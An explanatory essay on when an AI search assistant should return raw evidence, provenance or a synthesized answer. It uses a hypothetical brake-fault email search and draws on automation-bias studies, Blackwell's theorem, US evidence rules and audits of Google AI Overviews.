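# When an AI assistant should return raw evidence rather than a synthesized answer

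## What an assistant can return, and why the choice matters

An AI assistant that has searched documents, data or the web can return raw evidence, which is the unaltered documents, passages, records and tool outputs it found. Or it can write a synthesized answer, which states a conclusion in its own words in place of that material. Web search used to return only the evidence. Google ranked the pages, and people chose which to read and whom to believe. Its AI Overviews, machine-written summaries at the top of the results page, now put a single answer above the list, and Google reports that more than 2 billion people see them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in the spring of 2026 and got an overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, against 9.5% of the rest. People probably don't know that the wording of their search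 strongly affects whether they get an answer or a list of sources.

Some answers are much harder to check than others. For example, suppose a delivery company has found a fault in its vans' brakes. A safety officer asks an assistant to search the company's messages for any sign that staff knew of the fault before 1 March, and the assistant answers "no".

If the assistant had answered "yes", the officer could have opened the message it cited. It has nothing to cite for a "no", because people don't write to colleagues to say they are unaware of a brake fault. An officer who checks answers by following citations therefore can't check this one that way. Perhaps nobody wrote about the fault, or perhaps somebody did and the assistant missed it.

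### How the assistant arrives at "no"

Most assistants of this kind retrieve text first and then write from it. This takes four steps, and some material is lost at each.

The assistant first turns the request into a query, such as "brake fault". A search engine then ranks the messages. BM25, a widely used scoring formula, adds to a message's score for each query word it contains, and adds more for rarer words. A driver's message from January, "pedal goes right to the floor on van 12", contains neither query word, so it scores zero, while a newsletter about brake-pad prices scores well. Engines that compare meanings would do better here, but they would still rank some messages last. The assistant then keeps the top of the list and drops the rest. In an experiment on how people check AI output, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a retrieval tool that kept three paragraphs per answer.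 Finally, the model condenses the remaining messages into an answer. Even if they include a mechanic's note, "bled the brake lines on van 12 again, still soft", the model can mistake it for routine servicing and leave it out.

Commercial tools put limits on the selection step. OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, describes one setting for how much search text reaches the model before it writes, and another for how much the search tool may return over a long research run. If the second setting is left at its default, a run that needs to inspect many pages might stop at the cap. This makes a "no" hard to interpret, because a search that stopped at a limit can produce the same one-word answer as a search that ran out of relevant material.

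Systems that divide the search among several models condense the material again. In Anthropic's research feature, one agent plans the work and others search in parallel. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's account of it: "The essence of search is compression". According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's engineering posts, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) but typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The model that writes the "no" may therefore have read only summaries of the messages.

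These losses compound. Suppose each of the first three steps keeps a given relevant message 90% of the time. The message then reaches the writing step about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the archive holds only one relevant message, the assistant wrongly answers "no" at least 27% of the time. If it holds three, and the steps lose them independently, the chance of losing all three is about 2%. A false "no" is therefore most likely when there are few relevant messages, which is also when each one matters most. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because messages with similar wording tend to be lost together, as when three drivers all write "pedal" and never "brake".

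### Six things that could come back

The assistant could also have returned what it had produced at an earlier step. The options range from everything the search found to a conclusion alone, and each lets the officer check different things.

| What the assistant returns | What the officer can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The full result set | Whether any message the search returned shows knowledge of the fault | Messages the search never returned |
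| Selected documents, whole | What each message says, with its date, sender and thread | Whether the selection left out a telling message |
| Verbatim passages | The exact words on the point | The surrounding text, which may change their meaning |
| Passages with an explanation | The words, and whether the explanation fits them | The surrounding text, and anything the explanation passes over |
| An answer with links | Whether each linked source supports the sentence it follows | Any sentence without a link, and any source the assistant did not link |
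| An answer alone | Whether it squares with what the officer already knows | Everything else |

If the answer is "yes", any of the first five would give the officer something to work with. If it is "no", the options in the middle of the table become less useful. An answer with links becomes an answer alone, because there is nothing to link. Selected documents and passages can only be near misses, which are messages about brakes that the assistant judged irrelevant. These are still worth having, because an officer who knows the fleet may see at once that a mechanic who keeps bleeding the same brake lines is dealing with a fault. But the assistant chose these near misses too, so to test the "no" properly the officer needs the result set and an account of the search that produced it.

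A result set can take a long time to read because it can run to hundreds of messages, and the officer turned to an assistant to avoid reading them. Experiments like that of Irons and colleagues also show that people catch more errors with some forms than with others, so the fullest disclosure is not necessarily the most useful.

### Result set, provenance and discarded alternatives

Someone who says "Show me the evidence" may be asking for the result set, the provenance or the discarded alternatives. The result set is everything the search returned, including items the answer does not use. It might be 212 messages, including the mechanic's note. Provenance is the record of where each item came from and what the assistant did to it. The officer could use it to check which mailboxes the assistant searched, with which queries and over which dates, and whether it cut a long thread short. Discarded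 alternatives are the sources, readings and conclusions the assistant considered and rejected, such as the possibility that the mechanic's note described a fault rather than a routine service.

People easily confuse the three, and having one does not make up for lacking another. The officer could read all 212 messages and never learn that the assistant had skipped the workshop's group chat, because that information belongs to the provenance. Nor could the officer tell from a perfect log of mailboxes and queries that the assistant had found the mechanic's note and misread it. The driver's message about the pedal is in neither the result set nor the discards, and the only clue to it is in the provenance. An officer who sees there that the assistant searched only for "brake fault" can guess what that search would miss.

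Current products supply these things in part. In OpenAI's search tool, the links in the answer show only the most relevant references, but developers can request a separate "sources" field that lists every web address the model consulted. The tool also logs when the model searched, opened a page or looked for something within one, and usually which queries it ran. Developers can therefore get a result set as a list of addresses, plus some provenance. xAI's *Citations*, the equivalent guide for the Grok models, says the tool returns a list of all the sources an agent encountered by default. The list includes pages that the agent examined and found insufficiently relevant, but it doesn't mark them as such or give a reason, so readers can't tell whether the agent rejected an uncited page or just didn't need it.

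An AI Overview can cite sources that are missing from the search results listed below it. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that overviews cited did not appear among the first-page results for the same query. A person who checks an overview against those results is therefore partly checking it against different sources.

### Why an explanation is not raw evidence

When asked to explain its "no", the assistant might write that it searched 40,000 messages, found brakes mentioned only in connection with routine servicing, and saw no sign of a known fault. This explanation is more synthesized text from the model that wrote the answer, even though it looks like evidence. If the model misread the mechanic's note, "routine servicing" repeats the misreading in a more reassuring form.

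Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of a model's internal workings. Sun separates three qualities: faithfulness (the explanation reflects the computation that produced the output), plausibility (people find it coherent and understandable) and utility (it helps them do what they set out to do). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and then it may give people unwarranted confidence. An experiment by Irons and colleagues illustrates how easily a model produces plausible text on demand. They gave a model an answer, right or wrong, and told it to justify it. For some of the wrong answers, the model explained the mistake instead. Even so, participants who worked from the explanations were less likely to detect errors.

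Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not solve the officer's problem, because it describes the model and the officer wants to know about the staff. For example, what Sun calls highlight explanations mark the words in the input that most influenced the model's output. Those words are raw evidence, but the highlighting is not, because it describes how the model used them. For an overseer investigating the assistant itself, the model's written reasoning is part of the record under study, though Sun treats such reasoning as another form of explanation whose faithfulness needs testing.

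### Gathering information and making the decision

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had terms for this choice long before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. An assistant that returns the 212 messages has automated the first stage. If it ranks them and highlights the mentions of van 12, it has begun to automate the second. Answering "no" belongs to the third, because whether staff knew was for the officer to decide. If the assistant also filed the officer's report, it would have reached the fourth.

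*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation, reaching into later stages, lightens the workload and improves routine performance but weakens people's grasp of the situation and their ability to step in after a failure. The paper's own experiment put 204 students in charge of simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, including near misses, and left the judgment to the person. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself. Both versions failed on the same six of 30 conflicts. People whose software had been resolving conflicts fixed about as many of these as the highlighting group but took 12.1 seconds longer to do so. The highlighting group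 intervened more often when no conflict existed. Because the software in the second group acted rather than just advising, the comparison skips a stage and applies to a written answer only by analogy.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other information. The officer would show it by leaving the workshop's paper defect book unopened on the desk because the assistant answered "no". Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two errors that follow from this bias. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite other indications. A false "no" can lead to the other, an omission error, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid failed to detect it.

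Skitka's team had 80 students fly simulated flights with 100 events to respond to. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events, but it failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate. They also underrated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Across all 100 events, the group with the aid still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

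Expertise only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

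Those radiologists at least had a suggestion to argue with. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) hypothesise that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, and that this reassurance is harder to counter because it gives them nothing to scrutinise. Their paper is conceptual and does not test the idea, but Skitka's missed events fit it well. The brake case is slightly more hopeful because the officer asked a question and could ask for the search record when the reply came, an opportunity that a missing alert does not provide.

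Automation bias describes how a person handles information, whether or not the recommendation is right, while overreliance and underreliance describe outcomes. Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, as when the officer accepts the "no" and signs a statement that nobody knew, even though the mechanic's note is in the archive. Underreliance is rejecting an output when it is right. If the assistant had answered "yes" and quoted the mechanic, an officer who had seen such tools misread things before might have rejected the answer and signed the same false statement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of conversational search, notes that researchers have given underreliance less attention, although it can do as much harm.

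Neither outcome can be detected by measuring how much people trust an assistant or how often they agree with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will score well even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Longer answers make reliance even harder to measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that a language model's output can be partly correct. An officer who accepts all of a five-sentence summary may therefore be right about four sentences and wrong about the one that concerns van 12.

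## Deciding whether to return evidence, an answer or both

Whether an assistant should return evidence, an answer or both depends on how much time and effort the evidence takes to read, how much harm mistakes would do, and how many mistakes the officer would catch. An officer with unlimited time and skill should never do better with the answer than with the evidence, because the assistant computes its answer from the evidence it retrieved. A theorem from 1951 makes this precise. But the officer has only an afternoon and may not know much about brakes, so an answer could be more useful.

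### Why the evidence wins in theory

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another for every decision. He used "experiment" to mean anything that produces an observation whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. A search of the company's messages is an experiment because it is more likely to turn up messages suggesting that staff knew of the fault if they did know. Experiment X is more informative than experiment Y if, for every set of actions and losses, a person using X could achieve any expected losses they could achieve using Y.

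Let E be the evidence, S a summary of it and θ the truth. S is a garbling of E if the process that turns E into S, which may be partly random, makes no other use of the truth:

P(S | E, θ) = P(S | E)

The evidence is then at least as informative as the summary. Anyone who holds the evidence could write the summary by the same process and act on it in the same way, so they can't do worse. They might do better by using a detail that the summary omits. Blackwell compared the expected losses separately for each possible truth, so the result holds whatever the reader believed beforehand.

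How much a summary loses depends on the decision. Suppose a search can find a clear admission, an ambiguous note or nothing. The chance that staff knew is 95% after an admission, 30% after an ambiguous note and 5% after nothing. The assistant writes "yes" for an admission and "no" otherwise. If one in five "no" answers is based on an ambiguous note, an officer who gets a "no" should put the chance that staff knew at 10% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%).

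An officer who would discipline someone only if the chance exceeded 50% can rely on the summary, because neither an ambiguous note nor an empty search would bring the chance to 50%. But if the officer is deciding whether to interview the workshop, which is worth doing when the chance exceeds 15%, the messages could change the decision. An officer who read them would hold interviews whenever there was an ambiguous note, while one who saw only the "no" never would.

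*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling a garbled signal "uniformly worse", since it is exactly as good for the disciplinary decision. Two summaries that drop different details often can't be ranked. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes this point about medical classification, where moving the threshold for treatment can change which source of information is more valuable. An assistant that doesn't know how the officer will use its answer can't tell which details are safe to drop.

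Selecting evidence can also lose information. The 212 messages in the result set leave out most of the 40,000 in the archive, and a few selected passages leave out most of the 212. Verbatim passages can therefore have lost as much information as a written answer.

A language model can also add knowledge from its training. It may have learned that a brake pedal that stays soft after repeated bleeding often means a failing part, and an answer that uses this knowledge is not a garbling of the messages. Blackwell proved that when only two states are possible, such as whether or not staff knew, a report that is not a garbling of the evidence beats the evidence for at least one decision. An ideal reader would want both the evidence and the answer. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general rule that observing X and Y is more informative than observing X alone. A real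 reader might gain less, because reading the answer first can shape how they read the messages.

### What reading costs

In the economics paper *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model an adviser who cares only about the quality of the reader's decision and a reader who also wants to save the effort of taking in information. The reader can ignore any part of what the adviser provides, but the adviser can still sometimes improve the decision by withholding information.

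In their example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam where each answer is true, false or uncertain. If concentrating is fairly easy for the student, the teacher does best to present some of the true or false items as uncertain. If it is harder, the teacher should stress only one side of the uncertain items. The simplified lesson is wrong in places, but the student gives it full attention and does better than with the whole truth, part of which they would have ignored.

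With only two possible states, withholding evidence never helps in this model, because there is only one thing to learn. This result is a weaker argument than it looks for giving the officer all 212 messages on whether staff knew, and filtering only for broader questions such as what went wrong in the workshop. The model measures the effort of reading by how far the reader's beliefs move. If the 212 messages changed nothing, the model would treat reading them as no effort, even though the officer would have to read them to find that out.

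Lipnowski and colleagues also cite work by Lester, Persico and Visschers in which a judge chooses which evidence a jury may consider, and examining it takes jurors effort. In some of that work's examples, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors.

An assistant can attach evidence to an answer without requiring anyone to read it, but the attachment helps only if someone does. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who reads only part of the research that a drug company has published. The doctor's effort depends on how much they read, not on how much the company published. Similarly, if an assistant attached the 212 messages to a short answer, an officer who left them unopened would lose no time but would also have checked nothing.

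Evidence is also less useful to a reader who lacks the skill to interpret it. The mechanic's note that van 12's brakes were "still soft" after another bleeding would alarm a fleet engineer. An officer without that background might take it for routine servicing, as the assistant did, and still have the wrong answer after two hours of careful reading.

### Comparing expected losses

These considerations fit into one comparison. For each format the assistant could use:

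Expected loss = p(1 − c)A + (1 − p)rR + tw

- p is the chance that the assistant's answer is wrong.
- c, the catch rate, is the share of wrong answers that the checker catches.
- r is the share of right answers that the checker wrongly rejects.
- A is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and R the cost of rejecting a right one.
- t is the reading time in minutes, and w the cost of a minute.

Only c, r and t depend on the format. If the assistant returns evidence with no answer, the checker has nothing to accept or reject, so c becomes the share of questions the assistant would have answered wrongly that the checker gets right, and r becomes the share of questions the assistant would have answered correctly that the checker gets wrong. The formula includes no loss for a caught error, although the checker would still have to find the right answer.

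To estimate p for a "no", the officer has to guess how likely the archive was to hold a telling message. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it holds one and a 70% chance that it holds none. With the three-step losses assumed earlier, the assistant would miss that message about 27% of the time. If it never says "yes" when there is no such message, its "no" is wrong about 10% of the time (0.3 × 0.27 ÷ (0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7)).

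The numbers in the table are invented. They are based on a p of 10%, an R of $500 (a day of needless interviews) and a value of $1 a minute for the officer's time.

| | Answer alone | Answer with near misses | Full result set, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (c) | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| Right answers rejected (r) | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Reading time (t) | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 120 minutes |
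| Expected loss if A is $600 | **$67** | $72 | $195 |
| Expected loss if A is $3,000 | $295 | **$240** | $315 |
| Expected loss if A is $20,000 | $1,910 | $1,430 | **$1,165** |

The best format depends on the cost of accepting a wrong answer. The answer alone is best if that cost is below $800, the answer with near misses is best from $800 to $6,750, and the full result set is best above that. The choice therefore depends on why the officer is asking. An officer planning a staff briefing could accept a "no" without the evidence, but one about to sign a statement for a regulator should read the messages.

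The other inputs can flip it too. With A at $20,000, the answer with near misses overtakes the full result set if any one of these changes:

- the assistant's answers are wrong less than about 3.4% of the time
- reading the result set takes more than about 6.4 hours, which at the same pace means about 680 messages
- rejecting a correct "no" costs more than about $5,400, perhaps because the company would take its vans off the road
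- the officer catches fewer than about 37% of errors when reading the full set.

The catch rate is the hardest of these to guess. Experiments such as that of Irons and colleagues have measured it for several formats, but a tired officer on message 180 might do worse than a participant in a short study. The catch rate is also limited by the search, because the officer can't find a message that the search never returned. If the search failed to return two-thirds of the missed messages, even a perfect reader would catch only a third of the errors, and the full result set would be a worse choice than the shorter format. The officer's two hours would be better spent on new searches, for words such as "pedal".

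### A direct test of answers against search results

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured some of these inputs in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They asked 90 people recruited online to imagine running an urban delivery service and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave each person either a search engine, built on Bing, that returned links or a tool using a large language model (LLM), GPT-3.5, that returned a written answer with no sources. They ran the experiment in spring 2023, when no public interface let researchers build a tool that cited its sources.

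People using the LLM took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine. On the first four choices, accuracy was similar (95.3% with the LLM and 92.3% with the search engine), and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked the fifth pair to provoke an error. The LLM tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with them folded down. On that choice, 47% of the people using the LLM were right, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

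People were less careful than even the 47% suggests. Of the 51 people with the LLM, 24 received a correct response and chose the right car. The other 27 received a wrong response and all chose the wrong car, so nobody caught an error. Whether someone got a correct response depended partly on how they asked. Among people who made a single query, most who got a wrong response had pasted in the task's question, while those who got a correct one had tended to reword it. All 11 people who made four or more queries got correct responses. People with the LLM rated it about as reliable as the other group rated their own tool, so those it misled probably didn't notice.

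If one question in five were as hard for the model as the 4Runner question, LLM users would be right about 85.6% of the time and search users about 92.4%. The LLM would save 1.8 minutes per question but lead to about seven more mistakes per hundred questions. That trade is worthwhile only if a mistake does less harm than losing about 26 minutes, and choosing the wrong delivery vehicle does much more harm than that. On most real tasks the share of hard questions would be lower, and current models would make this mistake far less often. Both reduce p, but they don't make an answer without sources any easier to check.

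The conditions of the comparison also favored raw evidence. The search engine often led people to pages that already listed both measurements for both cars, so they could read the evidence quickly, but nobody has organized the company's messages that way.

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. They gave 120 people an LLM tool and three choices. This time the tool used GPT-3, an older model that output the probability of each word fragment it wrote. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements marked in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red marks.

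On the choice designed to mislead, 58% of the group shown both highlight colours were right, compared with 53% of those shown only red and 26% of those shown plain text. The highlighting helped by prompting people to ask again, so the improvement took an extra query. Among people who began the task by asking the tool to compare the cars directly, 15 of 31 in the highlighted groups made a meaningful follow-up query, compared with 2 of 19 in the plain-text group.

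These conditions favoured highlighting. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so a red mark was a good sign of an error, and asking again usually produced the correct answer. Even with such a reliable warning, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car. Ordinary models are often wrong with high confidence, and highlighting would then mark the error green.

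### The case for returning an answer

Speed matters because people have many questions and most are minor. An officer who spent two hours on each would answer four a day, and the delay might do more harm than an occasional mistake. People also like getting answers. In the first SUV experiment, participants rated their overall experience 4.41 out of 5 with the LLM tool and 3.10 with the search engine.

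Someone who reads slowly, works in a second language or listens through a screen reader may need several times as long as other readers to get through 212 messages. A short answer in plain words may be the only form they can use. If a designer uses an average reading time in the formula, it will understate the time these people need.

The argument for returning an answer is strongest when the assistant is better at the task than the person checking it. Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time, and a checker who reads the evidence catches half of its errors but wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers. In 1,000 questions, the checker fixes 5 mistakes and makes about 50 new ones. Even ignoring reading time, checking is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. As models improve, they will outperform their checkers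 on more questions.

This argument has two limits. An assistant that is right 99% of the time overall can still be usually wrong on one kind of question, as GPT-3.5 was about the 4Runner. Measuring accuracy also requires comparing a sample of answers with the evidence, so an organisation that stops keeping the evidence because the answers are good can't detect a later drop in accuracy.

### How courts decide when a summary will do

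US federal courts have rules for when a summary may replace the documents themselves. Under Rule 1002 in the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), anyone who wants to prove what a document contains must normally produce the original. Rule 1004 waives this requirement if the document isn't closely related to a controlling issue.

Rule 1006 makes an exception for voluminous documents, allowing a court to admit a summary, chart or calculation to prove their contents if it can't conveniently examine them. The documents must be admissible. The party offering the summary must also make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the court may order that party to produce them in court. The drafters' original note, reproduced in Casemine's *Fed. R. Evid. 1006*, called summaries of voluminous records "the only practicable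 means of making their contents available to judge and jury".

The current wording took effect on 1 December 2024. Conrad (2024), in *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure*, told judges that it also governs cases pending on that date, as far as is just and practicable. The evidence committee of the Judicial Conference (2023) had found that courts were misapplying the old version. Some judges held that these summaries were not evidence, some admitted a summary only if all the underlying documents were also in evidence, and some refused to admit one if any of those documents were in evidence.

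The committee note in *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* rejects all three positions. It accepts that in most cases the jury may examine only the summary and not the documents it covers. For that reason, a judge may exclude a summary that is inaccurate or argumentative, and must ensure that all parties have a fair opportunity to evaluate it.

Since the same date, Rule 107 has separately covered illustrative aids, which are diagrams, charts, simulations and summaries that a party uses to help the jury understand evidence or argument, without offering them as proof. A judge may allow an aid unless dangers such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweigh its usefulness. The aid is not evidence, and it stays out of the jury room unless all parties consent or the court finds good cause. The parties must still enter it in the record when practicable, so that an appeal court can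 see what the jury saw. The committee note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* warns that a party's aid may distort or oversimplify the evidence, and that jurors may mistake it for proof.

An assistant's answer can serve as a Rule 1006 summary or as an illustrative aid. An officer who relies on the "no" to sign a statement is using it as a summary. The answer should then be accurate and neutral, and anyone the statement affects should be able to read the messages. Because the "no" is a claim about the whole archive, the originals are all 40,000 messages, not just the few the assistant cites. An officer who uses the answer only to navigate the messages is treating it as an illustrative aid. That officer would do well to follow the jury-room rule by closing the answer and making the decision with the messages on screen.

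The comparison is imperfect because Rule 1006 relies on opposing lawyers, who have a reason to check the originals for mistakes. The officer has no opponent, so the linked originals may go unopened for years. An organisation that wants the same protection has to assign someone to check them.

US courts have not settled how to treat a summary written by AI. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes a proposed Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The committee was concerned that a program's unreliability can be hidden and that lawyers can't cross-examine a program. In May 2026 it preferred a redraft that would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but it did not yet recommend adopting the rule. The parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's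 *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

### Criteria for choosing

Rule 1006 suggests a sensible default for assistants of giving the answer and keeping the originals available. The considerations below can justify departing from that default or help determine how much evidence to show the checker.

- *Stakes.* The more a wrong answer would cost, the more reading it justifies. The waiver in Rule 1004 for documents that don't bear on a controlling issue follows the same logic.

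- *Reversibility.* An officer choosing which van to inspect first can act on an answer, because a mistake costs one inspection and soon comes to light. A signed statement to a regulator is hard to take back. Often the officer can do both in turn, inspecting van 12 today because of the answer and reading the messages before signing anything.

- *Whether people dispute the question.* If the workshop and the managers disagree about what "still soft" meant, a single answer takes a side, and people who need to make different decisions will want different details. The assistant should return the passages that support each reading. It should also show their surroundings. Under Rule 106, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require any further part that in fairness belongs with it.

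- *Whether the answer is "nothing found".* Because this answer has no citation to open, the assistant should always return the queries, the places it searched and the nearest misses along with it, even when the stakes are moderate. These take only a few minutes to read.

- *The checker's skill.* Evidence is worth most to someone who can interpret it. If the officer can't, the assistant could add an explanation of the technical terms, but that is more text from the model under test. It is better to send the mechanic's note to a fleet engineer. For a checker who is less accurate than the assistant and has nobody to ask, the answer alone may give the best result.

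- *Volume.* At the pace assumed in the example, 212 messages take two hours and all 40,000 would take about 377 hours, or roughly ten working weeks. Nobody will read that much, so beyond a few hundred items the realistic choice is between a summary with the originals open and a sample. When there are only three relevant messages, a summary saves almost nothing, and the assistant should simply show them.

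- *Privacy and confidentiality.* Staff messages may include medical details, complaints about colleagues or legal advice, and the officer may have no right to read them. Disclosure can also have consequences beyond the message itself. Under Rule 502, a company that deliberately waives attorney-client privilege by giving a message to a federal agency can lose protection for undisclosed messages on the same subject, if fairness requires considering them together. In these cases the assistant can return an answer or redacted passages, with a log of what it withheld, and someone with the right access can compare them with the originals. Writing an answer doesn't remove the problem, because a one-line summary of a colleague's medical leave discloses it as surely as the message would.

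## Testing a synthesized answer against its sources

When an assistant returns an answer and keeps its sources available, a checker needs a way to compare them without reading every source. The usual method is to break the answer into single claims and look up each one in its cited source, which reveals unsupported claims. Finding omissions requires a second test that starts from the sources.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

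Suppose the assistant had explained its "no" to the safety officer in a short report, with links to three messages:

> Staff did not know of a brake fault before 1 March. The workshop did routine brake services on van 12 on 9 January and 6 February. In February the supplier confirmed that its new pads had passed their safety test.

The officer first splits the report into claims that each state one fact. The second sentence contains four, and one grade for the whole sentence would hide any that were wrong. Each claim should also make sense by itself, so "both services were routine" becomes one claim about 9 January and another about 6 February. The officer then opens the message cited for each claim and grades it as supported, unsupported (the message doesn't back the claim) or contradicted (the message conflicts with the claim).

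| Claim | Cited message | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Staff did not know of a brake fault before 1 March | None | Unsupported |
| The workshop serviced van 12's brakes on 9 January | Workshop log, 9 January: "van 12, scheduled brake service" | Supported |
| The 9 January service was routine | The same log entry | Supported |
| The workshop serviced van 12's brakes on 6 February | Mechanic's note, 6 February: "bled the brake lines on van 12 again, still soft" | Supported |
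| The 6 February service was routine | The same note | Unsupported |
| The supplier confirmed in February that its pads had passed | Supplier's email, 20 February: "test results due mid-March" | Contradicted |

Only half the claims pass, and the most important one has no source. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the officer can ask for another source. If a source contradicts a claim, either the answer or the source is wrong, and the officer needs to find out which.

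Some grades take judgment. A fleet engineer who read "still soft" might call the claim about 6 February contradicted. Xu and colleagues used five grades to handle such cases in their audit of Google's AI Overviews. They graded a claim "clear" if a source stated it directly, "vague" if a source supported it only in broader terms, "ambiguous" if the cited sources disagreed, "incorrect" if a source contradicted it, and "omitted" if no cited source mentioned it. For example, they graded an overview's statement that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon "incorrect" because its sources described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

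Software can do the splitting and grading, but it makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues compared their claim-splitting program with human readers on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims it produced were faulty, but it missed 273 facts, or about one in six. A checker who uses such a program should skim the answer for facts the program missed.

### Vouching and tracing

Financial auditors test records in two directions, called vouching and tracing. In vouching, an auditor picks a sale from a company's ledger and looks for the delivery note behind it. This can expose a sale that never happened, but not one that the bookkeeper failed to record, because the auditor picks only from recorded sales. In tracing, the auditor picks a delivery note in the warehouse and follows it forward to the ledger, which can expose an unrecorded sale.

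Vouching means checking each claim in an answer against its source. To trace, the officer picks a message from the result set and checks whether the report reflects it. Suppose a dispatcher wrote in one of the 212 messages, on 20 February, "don't give van 12 to the new drivers until the brakes are sorted". The report doesn't cite that message, so the officer could check every sentence against its cited source and never see it.

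Tracing an answer to its sources matters most when the answer is "no" and no passage can be cited to support it. In one example from *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times report that the Miami Herald republished in 2026, someone asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview's answer was that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's own website, which listed Ma among 165 inductees. Anyone who started from that list would have caught the error.

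Random sampling is a poor way to choose which messages to trace when a single message could overturn the answer. If only one of the 212 messages would do so, a random sample of 26 has a 12% chance of including it. It is better to start with the messages most likely to matter. Before reading the report and being swayed by it, the officer could write down what would change the conclusion, such as a driver's complaint, a repeated repair or a van taken off the road, and then look for those things in the result set. Tracing can't find messages that the search never returned, and estimating their number takes a different method.

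### What an audit of 98,020 claims found

The audit by Xu and colleagues is a large-scale example of vouching. Their 55,393 queries produced 7,583 overviews, of which they could test 7,491. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split these into 98,020 claims, about 13 per overview, and compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited.

The model graded 84.6% of claims clear and 4.4% vague, so 89.0% had some support. It graded the other 11.0% omitted (7.0%), incorrect (2.7%) or ambiguous (1.4%). Every claim had support in 41.9% of overviews, and fewer than half did in 2.7%. Support for the claims was largely independent of the credibility of the cited sites.

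Xu and colleagues call omission the dominant failure, but in their audit an "omitted" claim is one that the overview makes and the cited pages lack. The term is easy to misread because a summary's omissions are usually the important things it leaves out. The researchers did not check whether the overviews left out material from the pages, so the 11.0% doesn't count such cases.

The 11.0% may be too high. The researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, so a claim that Google took from a YouTube video could count as unsupported. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a site were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, mostly because weather pages had changed by the time the crawler read them. An organisation that wants to test its assistant's answers later should save each source as it stood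 when the assistant used it.

### Accuracy and support in the Oumi analysis

The New York Times asked the AI start-up Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews and published the results in April 2026. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers that OpenAI wrote to test language models. It ran the questions in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the most complex ones, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

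Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two tests, but the share of correct answers whose linked pages didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%, so readers could confirm fewer answers from the links. (Oumi's own figure for February is 39%.)

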